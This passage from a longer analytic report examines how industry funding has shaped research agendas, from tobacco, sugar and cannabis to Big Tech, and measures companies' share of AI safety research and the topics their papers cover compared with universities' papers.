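The gap is much smaller than the one Barnes and Bero found for tobacco, though the two are hard to compare. Barnes and Bero looked at reviews of whether a product is dangerous, while the smaller gap comes mostly from trials of whether a product works. The tobacco figure is a poor guide to how far industry money usually shifts conclusions.

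### Food, alcohol and cannabis

Research on food gives more direct evidence about how sponsors affect which questions get studied. Fabbri and colleagues sorted projects sponsored by the food industry by topic. *The intersections of industry* reports that 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. Both can contribute to obesity and diabetes, but only research on processed food threatens the sponsors' sales. The evidence would be stronger with the same figures for publicly funded projects, since exercise might be a popular topic regardless of who funds the research.

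The best-known example is Coca-Cola's research on exercise, which O'Connor and Freeborn used to explain how true findings can mislead. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that critics accused the company of using its research partnerships with universities to control which topics researchers studied and to appear concerned about public health. They also report that reviews by researchers with soda-industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. The industry may therefore have influenced both what researchers studied and what they concluded.

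The newer cannabis industry seems to have made similar choices. In November 2018, a month after Canada legalised cannabis, two universities announced research chairs with money from cannabis companies. According to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, the topics included the plant's medical potential, varieties for cold climates, laboratory production methods and the use of cannabis against opioid overdoses. Research on all of these could help the companies grow or sell more cannabis, but it could also produce useful knowledge. The topics of two universities' chairs can't show that anyone neglected research on harms.

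The evidence on alcohol is mostly testimony. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* quotes the researcher Stein as saying that the industry funds research on only certain kinds of issues and leaves out many important policy questions. Two other researchers, McCambridge and Hartwell, were surprised by how little anyone had measured.

Industries have also taken part in planning public research. In the 1970s the US National Cancer Institute ran a programme whose main goal was a safe cigarette. It invited tobacco companies onto the planning committee because they understood the product better than its own staff and would have to make any new cigarette. At about the same time, America's dental research institute was in contact with the sugar industry while planning its programme against tooth decay. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes both programmes as harm reduction,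 meaning they tried to reduce the damage from a product people went on using.

The sugar and tobacco industries also shared staff. Robert Hockett, the first scientific director of the research foundation that sugar companies founded in 1943, joined the tobacco committee in 1954. Companies were present at the planning stage, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that they set the goal, since officials may have preferred harm reduction for their own reasons.

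### The comparison with Big Tech

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla argue that large technology companies' funding of universities resembles tobacco companies' funding. They say the tobacco money served four purposes: it made the companies look responsible, gave them influence over universities' events and decisions, shaped individual scientists' research plans, and helped the companies find friendly academics. They then look for equivalents among technology companies.

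Some examples from Google closely resemble what companies did in tobacco, drugs and food. Leaked documents showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers and required them to consult policy and public-relations staff about certain topics. A former employee in Google's policy department described deliberately using a professor's work to influence policy.

Other examples are weaker. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a University of Toronto law conference after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain that had sold tobacco to a minor. For technology companies, Abdalla and Abdalla mainly cite their presence at conferences. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, every ethics workshop but one from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception's organisers included the heads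 of AI at four banks. An organiser's employer may affect a workshop's programme, but the count does not show that this happened.

Their main data concern computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites for awards and grants from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They counted anyone who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020 as working on ethics. For many professors they could not tell who had paid for their research, so the true share with company funding could lie anywhere in a wide range:

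| Faculty | Number | Funding unknown | Company-funded, among those with known funding | Possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| At least one ethics paper | 49 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The last column gives the figure if none of the professors with unknown funding had company money, and then the figure if all of them did. Even the low figures show that company funding was common. But professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have it than other AI professors, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled out ethicists. Companies may have been funding AI research in general, a possibility that Abdalla and Abdalla raise.

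They also used a wider definition that added company-funded doctoral study and any past job, including an internship. By this measure, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had a tie to one of the companies. A summer job ten years ago counts the same as a current grant under this definition. Mohamed Abdalla would also count as having a tie, because he once interned at Google.

Neither measure records what the professors chose to study, so the data show that companies had an opportunity to influence research, but not that they used it. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove intent, because no lawsuit has made the companies' files public, as lawsuits did for tobacco. They think the money biases research anyway, since academics who need grants will lean towards what the funder likes. That is plausible, but a study of research topics would have to test it.

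They also acknowledge that the four universities they studied are among the richest in the field, so the results may not hold elsewhere. They note that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is harder to show that an algorithm has damaged a society than that a cigarette has killed a smoker. They chose the tobacco comparison partly for its emotional force, because they had found that academics took conflicts of interest more seriously when tobacco was mentioned. But a reader's dislike of tobacco companies is not evidence about Google, even if the comparison is persuasive.

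### How well the comparison fits AI safety

Cigarette companies denied the dangers of their product for decades, whereas AI companies often publicise the dangers of theirs. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI companies also pay people to look for dangerous behaviour in their own models. The tobacco council's lawyers would have rejected such projects, so AI companies' research funding can't simply be equated with the tobacco industry's.

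Critics reply that a company can also steer research by choosing which dangers to stress. If officials and scientists are busy with future catastrophes, they may have less time to address biased decisions, fraud or teenagers' dependence on chatbots, which a company could be sued over now. Companies may welcome research on some dangers and resist it on others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the case of Timnit Gebru, who they say was fired by Google after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned.

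This kind of distraction would work differently from Coca-Cola's, which depended on the same harm having two possible causes. A future catastrophe doesn't explain why a teenager is lonely today, so research on catastrophe doesn't weaken the evidence for everyday harms. The critics must instead argue that the two compete for attention, staff and money. That competition could be strong in a small field or in a legislature with time for only one AI bill. But alarm about catastrophe might also make people more suspicious of AI companies and increase support for work on everyday harms. Deciding between these effects requires evidence about where attention and money went, which can't be found in the companies' statements.

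The search for a safe cigarette resembles AI safety research more closely than the tobacco council's work does. Much safety research tries to make models less dangerous while companies continue to build and sell them. This could do a lot of good, because developers can change a model's behaviour far more than a manufacturer can change what burning tobacco does to the lungs. But whether a company should release a model at all is a separate question, and a sponsor has an obvious reason to prefer research on improving the product.

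Tobacco companies also helped decide how others measured their products. According to Bero, they gathered the evidence behind international standards for measuring tar and nicotine, and those standards wrongly implied that low-tar cigarettes were healthier. Their data also helped produce an American ventilation standard that was based on comfort and ignored the health effects of smoke. AI companies design many of the evaluations that outsiders use to judge their models. An evaluation could be done honestly and give accurate results, as a tar measurement could, and still measure something that matters less than people think.

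AI companies have more power over researchers than tobacco companies had, because they control access to what researchers want to study. Scientists could buy cigarettes in any shop and compare the health of smokers and non-smokers without the industry's permission. The Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama linked passive smoking to lung cancer in 1981, in a study that the industry then spent years trying to discredit. But researchers usually need a leading AI company's help to examine its unreleased models or records of how people use its chatbot. Abdalla and Abdalla conclude that academics who want to do critical work must often accept a conflict of interest to get access.

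The company can also change the product during a study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while outside academics were studying its platforms' effects on the 2020 American election. The measures reduced the harmful content users saw during the study, but the academics' papers did not mention them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. An AI company could similarly update a chatbot during a study of its users.

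Drug companies have less freedom than tobacco or food companies to choose what they study. An American company that wants to sell a new drug must pay for trials, and the Food and Drug Administration examines the results before deciding whether to approve it. Much of the industry's research money therefore goes to questions that the law requires someone to answer, so heavy company funding doesn't by itself show that companies chose the agenda. The favourable results that Cochrane found suggest that such rules don't remove bias from the answers, but the rules do make questions harder to avoid. The maker of a sleeping pill can't leave dependence out of its research, while the maker of a companion chatbot has much more freedom to do so.

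## How much AI safety research has company authors or company money

Estimates of companies' share of AI safety research range from about 3% to about a third. Most of the difference comes from which papers researchers include, but how they define company involvement also matters. Some researchers look at where the authors work, while others look at who paid for the study or at the authors' past jobs and grants.

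### Four measures

The simplest measure counts a paper as company research if at least one author works for a company, which readers can usually check on the paper's first page. But a paper with one company author out of twenty counts as much as a paper written entirely by company employees. A paper with both company and university authors can also count fully toward both shares, so the two can add up to more than 100%.

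Fractional counting divides a paper among institutions according to how many of its authors each one employs. Strauss and colleagues used it because many computer science papers have dozens of authors from several institutions, and they divided citations in the same way. The method gives all authors equal credit, but a company's only author on a paper may have proposed the whole study or only arranged access to a model.

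Other researchers look for company money in a paper's acknowledgements. This identifies grants to university researchers, which a list of the authors' employers would miss. It misses grants that the authors leave out, and also much in-house research, because company staff have little reason to thank their employer for their salaries.

The broadest measure includes authors' personal ties to companies, such as earlier jobs, internships and grants for other work. Abdalla and Abdalla used it when they counted ethics researchers who had once been interns. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites a study that examined papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals and found that 59% had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

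Suppose four people write a paper on detecting deception in a language model. Two work for an AI lab, one is a professor, and one is a doctoral student who once spent a summer as an intern at a different AI company. They thank only a government science agency in the acknowledgements. Now suppose instead that the lab gave the professor a grant for the same study, and that the professor and the student wrote the paper alone and thanked the lab for the money.

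| Measure | Two lab employees among four authors | Lab grant, no lab authors |
|---|---|---|
| Any company author | One company paper | None |
| Fractional counting | Half a company paper | None |
| Acknowledged funding | None | One company paper |
| Wider personal ties | One company paper | One company paper |

If a paper with four authors, two of them from a company lab, gets 100 citations, the lab gets credit for all 100 when one company author is enough to count the whole paper, and for 50 under fractional counting, which splits credit equally among the authors.

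None of these four measures records who chose the research question, which matters most for a research agenda. They would give the same results whether the professor planned the study and approached the lab only to get access to its model, or the lab designed the study and invited the professor to make it look independent.

Researchers with two employers are also difficult to count. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. Gyevnár works at Carnegie Mellon University, while Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind. Under fractional counting, Google DeepMind could be credited with half of the paper, a quarter of it or none, depending on how Kasirzadeh's second affiliation is treated. Strauss and colleagues gave each author one affiliation, choosing an institution in their study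 where possible. That rule would not settle this case, because their study included both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind.

### Company involvement in AI research as a whole

Most figures on company involvement cover AI research in general. In a 2023 *Science* article, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a notice from the research group where Ahmed and Thompson worked, summarises their argument. At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with a company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About a fifth of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did by 2020.

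*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* measured acknowledged funding instead, using 49,811 papers from ten conferences. The share of papers that acknowledged company money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The company share for 2020 was therefore 38% by authorship but 11% by acknowledged funding. The two studies covered different conferences, but much of the gap probably comes from in-house papers that don't acknowledge any funding.

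Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit funders supported 51% of AI safety papers and companies supported 10%. The rest named no funder. About 12% of the company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funders and 2% of those that named no funder. Company money may have made the research better or more visible, or companies may have picked researchers whose work would have been highly cited anyway.

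*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with a company author seems to have peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fallen notably. The fall may only mean that companies publish less of their research. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and suggest that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. A company that publishes less does not necessarily have less influence, since it can still hire researchers, award grants and control access to its models.

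The share of AI preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) with a company author shows no clear fall between 2021 and 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 AI preprints from those years. They could not identify the authors' employers for roughly a third of these, so they checked 50 such papers by hand for each year and used the results to estimate the rest. With that correction, the share was about 36% in both 2021 and 2025. Among the papers whose authors' employers they could identify, it fell from 38% to 35%.

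Coakley and colleagues also counted theoretical papers, which helps test the fear that companies crowd out theory. Theory fell from 10% of the papers in 2014 to 6% in 2024, but the conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024, so the number of theoretical papers rose roughly sixfold. Theory's share also kept falling after the share of papers with company authors peaked, which weakens the case that those authors caused the decline. This is only indirect evidence about AI safety research, because most of these papers concern machine learning in general and few are likely to be about alignment.

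### Counts of safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a project at Georgetown University that tracks scientific research. It counts English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 and credits each article to every organisation with at least one author. It defines highly cited articles as the 10% with the most citations in each year.

| Organisation | Safety articles | Citations per article | Highly cited articles |
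|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 57 | 145 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 74 | 86 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 200 | 119 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 100 | 86 |

The next companies are IBM with 241 articles, Amazon with 194 and Tencent with 162. The ten most productive companies have a total of 1,787 articles, or fewer if some articles have authors from two of the companies. American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the world total, so the total must be about 56,000. By this count, the ten companies contributed to about 3% of AI safety research. The share for all companies would be higher, because it would include smaller companies and company authors whose employers are not listed.

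Articles with company authors make up a larger share of highly cited safety research than of safety research overall. Google contributed to about 0.6% of all safety articles and about 2% of the highly cited ones. It ranked first for highly cited articles in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which used data from 2017 to 2022. In the newer figures, it ranks third, behind Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon.

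OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from ETO's ten leading companies, even though other researchers widely cite their safety work. They are missing partly because ETO defines safety very broadly. Its clusters of safety research include gender bias, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning, as well as "data poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. The German engineering company Bosch is in the top ten with 93 articles, and Baidu is tenth with 76.

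The other part may be that research databases miss what the labs publish on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open database, and had to collect them from the company's site. ETO uses a different collection of papers but could have a similar gap.

The estimate of a third comes from Strauss and colleagues' sample, in which companies produced 383 of 1,178 safety papers. They chose five companies and six universities in advance, so the percentage depends on that choice. Adding another ten universities would have lowered the companies' share, even if the companies had published the same papers.

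There is no standard list of AI safety papers from which to calculate the share with company authors or funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore had to assemble their own set to compare safety research with AI ethics research. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the proceedings of the field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added others from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780.

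Decisions like these can greatly change the company share. Suppose a sample has 1,000 peer-reviewed papers, and 150 of them, or 15%, are by companies. Adding 200 papers from company websites raises the share to 350 out of 1,200, or 29%. Leaving those papers out would hide much of what the labs do, but including them without also searching the websites of small charities and university groups would exaggerate the labs' share.

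There is even less evidence about company money in safety research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* sorted its papers into five broad fields, including computer vision and language processing, but safety was not one of them. The company-funded share was 10% in machine learning and 11% in language processing. If safety papers at those conferences were funded similarly, about a tenth of them would acknowledge company money. That estimate is little better than a guess, because safety researchers have their own donors and often publish outside conferences.

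### Who writes with whom

Doctoral students in social science at Columbia University mapped who had written with whom in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, to examine how closely companies and outside researchers work together, which counts of papers do not show. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and following discussions on social media and safety forums, then checked their choices against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook.

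The three institutions that produced the most of the 200 papers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But elite universities ranked well above them in eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions that collaborate with other well-connected institutions. A lab that writes most of its papers alone can publish many and still have few links to other institutions. The students concluded that the labs were surprisingly insular.

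More than 95% of the authors nevertheless belonged to one connected network, in which a chain of co-authors links any two people. To find out who connected the network, the students measured how often each person lay on the shortest chain between two others. People who had listed more than one affiliation across their papers made up less than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of the top quarter on this measure. Most of these people had moved between sectors in mid-career, and few had simply taken a company job after their doctorate.

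These movers can make the sectors look more collaborative than they are. Suppose a researcher writes two papers with colleagues at Berkeley, joins Anthropic and writes two more with colleagues there. The researcher now connects the two groups on the map, even if nobody at Anthropic has written a paper with anybody who was at Berkeley at the time. Some of the apparent co-authorship between companies and universities may therefore be the result of hiring.

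The students published their map and asked for criticism. One reader thought 200 papers was far too few and pointed to fellowship programmes, which pair newcomers with experienced mentors from universities and companies. One programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, and the reader estimated that including the papers from all these programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. Including them might also make universities look less central, because fellows often list the university where they are studying even when they did the work elsewhere. The map could also miss some company involvement when a mentor came from a company. The students agreed that this might distort their results and said they would check.

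Another reader objected that the students had mapped the papers that a particular community already admires. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has about 5,000 citations, and even a strict selection from the citing papers would give a much larger and different field. The students replied that any hand-picked sample reflects opinions, and that they planned to repeat the analysis with a larger sample.

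The objection about the canon is more serious for anyone studying company influence. Company papers attract more citations on average, so they will make up a larger share of a list of famous papers than of a list of all papers. That may be why the labs come first among the students' 200 papers while universities come first among ETO's 56,000. The labs' lead in the smaller sample is better evidence of their prominence than of how much of the field's research they do.

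*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* is a much larger study of co-authorship, but it examines the division between safety and ethics research. It covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics to classify each paper as safety, ethics or between the two, and classified each author by their papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. When they shuffled the labels at random, they almost never got this much separation. More than 85% of the connections between the two communities came from 5% of the papers.

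The two communities are less separate than these figures suggest. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had used keywords from both. Individual papers may still say little about the other community's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model judge how much each paper in their own collection discussed those ideas, and about 95% hardly did.

The division between safety and ethics researchers bears on the suspicion that companies draw attention away from everyday harms, because ethics researchers study many of those harms. But the keywords in *Mind the Gap!* describe what people write about, not where they work, so the study can't show whether company staff belong mostly to the safety side or whether company money widened the gap. It also leaves out preprints and papers that appear only on company websites. The researchers have published their data, so someone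 could add each author's employer and check whether university researchers move towards safety topics after they start writing with company staff. Without that analysis, the division is equally consistent with the two communities having begun with different priorities and kept them.

### Whether co-authorship is a main channel of influence

Strauss and colleagues report finding "surprisingly little" co-authorship between companies and universities, which weakens the case that co-authorship is a main way companies influence outside research. Company employees who work on a joint project help decide what it is about, but if joint papers are rare, most outside researchers never experience this influence.

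The remark appears in a footnote without a number, and their method could miss some collaboration. Their 383 company papers and 795 university papers add up to their total of 1,178, so they must have put every joint paper in only one group. They also included only six universities, all American, so a paper by OpenAI and the University of Oxford would not count as a collaboration between the two groups.

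Their fractional counts suggest that such outside partners are common. Dividing the credit for each paper reduced the total by about two-fifths, because that share belongs to authors employed outside the eleven institutions. A small sample of universities can therefore miss many co-authors. The drop does not show how often companies collaborate, since some of the outside authors worked with the university researchers and others with the companies.

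In AI research generally, most papers with a company author also have authors from outside industry. Maganur and Kejriwal's figures imply that about three-quarters of the preprints with a company author also had a university author. Coakley and colleagues tested their method on 400 older conference papers that other researchers had classified by hand. Of these, 69 had a company author, and only 11 of those came entirely from companies.

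Maganur and Kejriwal nevertheless describe collaboration between the sectors as suppressed, because they compare it with what chance would produce:

collaboration index = actual share of joint papers ÷ share expected if authors teamed up at random

Suppose 80% of authors work at universities, 20% work at companies and every paper has four authors. If teams formed at random, 41% of papers would have only university authors and less than 1% would have only company authors, so about 59% would have both. If only 20% actually have both, the index is 20/59, or about 0.34. Maganur and Kejriwal found values between 0.23 and 0.37 in most months, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after estimating the missing affiliations. The index did not rise as the field grew.

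Random teams are a demanding standard because people mostly write with colleagues and students at their own institution. If Stanford and Oxford counted as separate sectors, their researchers would probably also score far below 1. A low index shows that company and university researchers mix much less than they could, but not that joint papers are rare or that company co-authors have little effect on them.

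Evidence about that effect is scarce. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined 20,549 papers from two conferences between 2010 and 2023 and found that 1,919, or about 9%, were written jointly by company and university researchers. Most of these had a university researcher as first author, which usually means that person did most of the work. The joint papers did not differ significantly in content from the others.

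If company co-authors regularly drew academics into topics they would otherwise have ignored, the joint papers should have looked different from other papers in the field. But this comparison would not detect a company's influence if the rest of the field had already moved in the same direction. The companies in the comparison also differ from those that dominate debates about safety. The most frequent company partners were Microsoft's laboratory in Asia and Alibaba, and eight of the ten most frequent academic partners were Chinese.

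The Columbia map and Strauss and colleagues' footnote both suggest that the leading labs write fewer safety papers with universities than expected from their size. Neither is strong evidence, but none of the safety figures clearly contradicts them. If these labs steer the field, they probably do so less through joint papers than through their own widely cited research, their hiring, and the access and money they give others.

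Joint papers could still matter if they change the interests of professors who train many students. Counting papers will not reveal this. A researcher would have to track academics' topics from before their first paper with a lab until several years after it, and compare them with the topics of similar academics who never wrote with a lab.

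## What company safety papers study, compared with university papers

Leading AI companies devote a slightly larger share of their published AI research to safety than leading universities do. Company safety papers are mostly about training and testing models, while university researchers write more about bias, misinformation and medicine. Neither group has published much on addiction or the loss of human skills.

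### Training and testing

The most detailed comparison comes from Strauss and colleagues, who collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. To find the safety papers, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", then used a language model to remove papers about other subjects. They also used a language model to assign each of the remaining 1,178 papers to one of eight categories.

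Safety papers made up 16% of the companies' generative AI research and 12% of the universities', counted by share of authors. An appendix gives lower totals for generative AI papers, which would raise the companies' share to about 20% and the universities' to about 14%.

Only one of the eight categories covers policy and governance, and most of the work is technical. The overall figures are therefore a poor measure of how much either group studies laws and institutions, though Strauss and colleagues found that companies published few papers in the policy category.

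Company papers were concentrated in alignment and testing, and both categories grew quickly. University researchers gave much more attention to bias, and might ask whether a model gives worse medical advice to some groups of patients or ranks job applicants differently by race. Strauss and colleagues also found that company researchers increasingly treated bias as part of a model's personality, to be corrected in training, rather than as a pattern of errors to measure once people use the product.

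The categories make the companies' focus look somewhat narrower than it was, because they count several papers on persuasion and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, as alignment research, although these papers concern how a product affects people. Testing before release is also normal at universities. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to examine the testing papers more closely and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with products in use. The proportion seems to have been similar for companies and universities.

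Companies and universities differ much more in how often their papers are cited. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. After Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic, a company paper still had about 4.5 times a university paper's odds of being among the most cited 1%.

A few papers account for much of the citation gap. The dataset is missing an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. Many people cite such a paper because they use its method, and some of them are building products rather than studying safety. The gap shows that company research is prominent, but it is a poor measure of how many people have taken up the companies' safety questions.

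### High-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues mainly criticise companies for neglecting the settings where their products could do harm. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight risky areas, such as "hospital" for medicine and "persuasive" for effects on behaviour. About 67 company papers (4% of the companies' generative AI research) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities') matched. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 such papers. The shortfall is about 26 papers across five companies in more than five years.

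Some areas differ far more than the average does:

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
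| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

University researchers wrote about medicine and misinformation at two to three times the companies' rate. Companies wrote about factual and coding errors at twice the universities' rate, perhaps because customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact or writes broken code. Excluding work on factual and coding errors, the overall figures would be roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities.

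Company and university researchers gave almost equal attention to effects on behaviour, and neither group had published anything on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. Companies had a commercial reason to avoid these subjects, but university researchers had no product to protect. Their lack of data on how people use chatbots may explain the gap in their work.

These counts are a rough guide to research on harm. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, so a paper on summarising clinicians' notes could have matched the medical search words. The search words for behaviour included "reward-hacking", meaning that a model exploits a loophole in its training goal. A study of loneliness among chatbot users might have contained none of the search words.

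### A forecast about neglected topics

Delaney and colleagues used a narrower definition of safety research and looked only at companies. They searched an online preprint archive and the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for papers published between January 2022 and July 2024. They listed 11 approaches from existing research agendas and assigned each of the 80 papers to the one that fitted best. They then used their analysis of companies' incentives to forecast where company research would grow.

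| Approach | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgements | 31 | Remains well studied |
| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model from its internal workings | 19 | Remains well studied |
| Robustness: preventing failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Remains well studied |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Remains well studied |
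| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing attempts to gain power | 3 | Some growth |
| Honesty: getting models to report what they believe | 3 | Some growth |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some growth |
| Control: limiting the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | Some growth |
| Safety by design: building systems that are safe from the start | 2 | Little growth |
| Model organisms: building misaligned models in order to study them | 1 | Little growth |
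| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm when AI systems interact | 0 | Little growth |

The first four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. A company could have both good and bad reasons to study evaluations. Regulators increasingly expect companies to test their models, and a company that designs the tests can fit them to its own systems. It could also make the tests look rigorous while keeping them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and charities to fund work on evaluations regardless of how much companies do.

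They expected three areas to stay neglected because companies have little to gain from them. Model organisms can alarm the public and create legal risks. In multi-agent safety, it may be unclear whose system caused an accident, so no single company has a strong reason to prevent it. Safety by design, which includes agent foundations and attempts to prove mathematically that a system is safe, could take many years and might produce systems less capable than those companies already sell.

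The forecast had exceptions. Anthropic researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue that work whatever the incentives. Google DeepMind had a team working on multi-agent systems and had released Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation. Delaney and colleagues' search missed this work, partly because some titles lacked the right keywords and some first authors worked elsewhere, so the zero in the table understates what the company was doing.

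Nobody seems to have repeated the count for the same three companies. The nearest substitute is *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about AI safety, and 59% of those appeared in 2025, the first full year after the forecast. Only three safety papers were mainly about model organisms, 19 about multi-agent safety and 37 about agent foundations.

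The three areas make up less than 3% of the total, which seems to support the forecast. But control, which Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up, had only two papers, so the conference counts don't separate the topics that suit companies from those that don't. The counts also leave out papers published only on company websites, which could include much of the labs' work on model organisms or control. They therefore can't confirm the forecast about companies, though it may have been right.

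University researchers, who write most conference papers, have also published little on these subjects. Companies' incentives can't fully explain that neglect unless those incentives also influence university researchers, for example through the hope of a job. Other explanations are at least as plausible. Agent foundations is hard to make progress on, and a young topic such as control may not yet have produced many conference papers.

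### Ethics and everyday harms

Companies look less engaged when researchers count work on responsible AI, which covers the ethical, social and legal effects of AI. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) examined peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 by companies that held at least one AI patent. Of the 519 companies that had published AI research, 34.5% had also published on responsible AI.

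They also compared the 100 companies that published the most AI papers with 100 leading universities. On average, responsible AI made up a smaller share of the companies' AI research than of the universities'. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates comparable to those of elite universities. Company researchers wrote or co-wrote half of the 50 most cited papers from the three main responsible AI conferences.

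Ahmed and colleagues' result seems to contradict the finding that companies publish proportionally more on safety, but the two studies define their subjects differently. Strauss and colleagues would count a paper on making a chatbot follow instructions as safety research, but it would probably not count as responsible AI. The companies also differ, since many holders of AI patents are not AI labs. Ahmed and colleagues' data stop in 2022, before most of the growth in chatbots, and exclude papers that were not peer reviewed.

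Ahmed and colleagues analysed the abstracts of 391 responsible AI papers written entirely by company researchers and 10,408 written entirely by university researchers. The company papers were more often about making AI decisions explainable, improving models' accuracy and measuring fairness. University researchers wrote more about human rights, accountability, moral questions and the environment. Both groups studied privacy. The pattern held under several methods of analysis. The companies' range of topics also became narrower over time.

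Company and university papers had largely similar themes in general AI research, and differed only when the subject was the effects of AI on people. Companies may avoid questions that could embarrass them, but the difference could also arise because they employ mostly technical people, while universities also have philosophers, lawyers and sociologists. A fairer test would compare computer scientists at companies with those at universities.

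*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) comes closer to that test because it covers leading technical conferences as well as company documents. It examines two harms of relying too much on chatbots, addiction and deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising). Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the documentation of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, for terms related to these and other risks. From 2022 to 2025, companies regularly discussed discrimination, offensive content and factual errors, and increasingly discussed cyberattacks and weapons. They seldom discussed addiction or deskilling.

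The technical conferences had much the same gap. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only ten were about threats to users' thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. They found similar priorities at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes critics of the industry. Researchers who study these harms mostly publish elsewhere.

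Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect. Companies concentrate on risks that the law covers and on problems that put customers off. Dependence develops over many conversations, so it is harder to see than harms that appear in a single answer. Researchers under pressure to publish choose problems they can solve quickly. Finally, industry has captured academic research because it leads in computing power and talent, and academics follow its direction. The first four reasons could produce the same neglect without the fifth, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perceptions.

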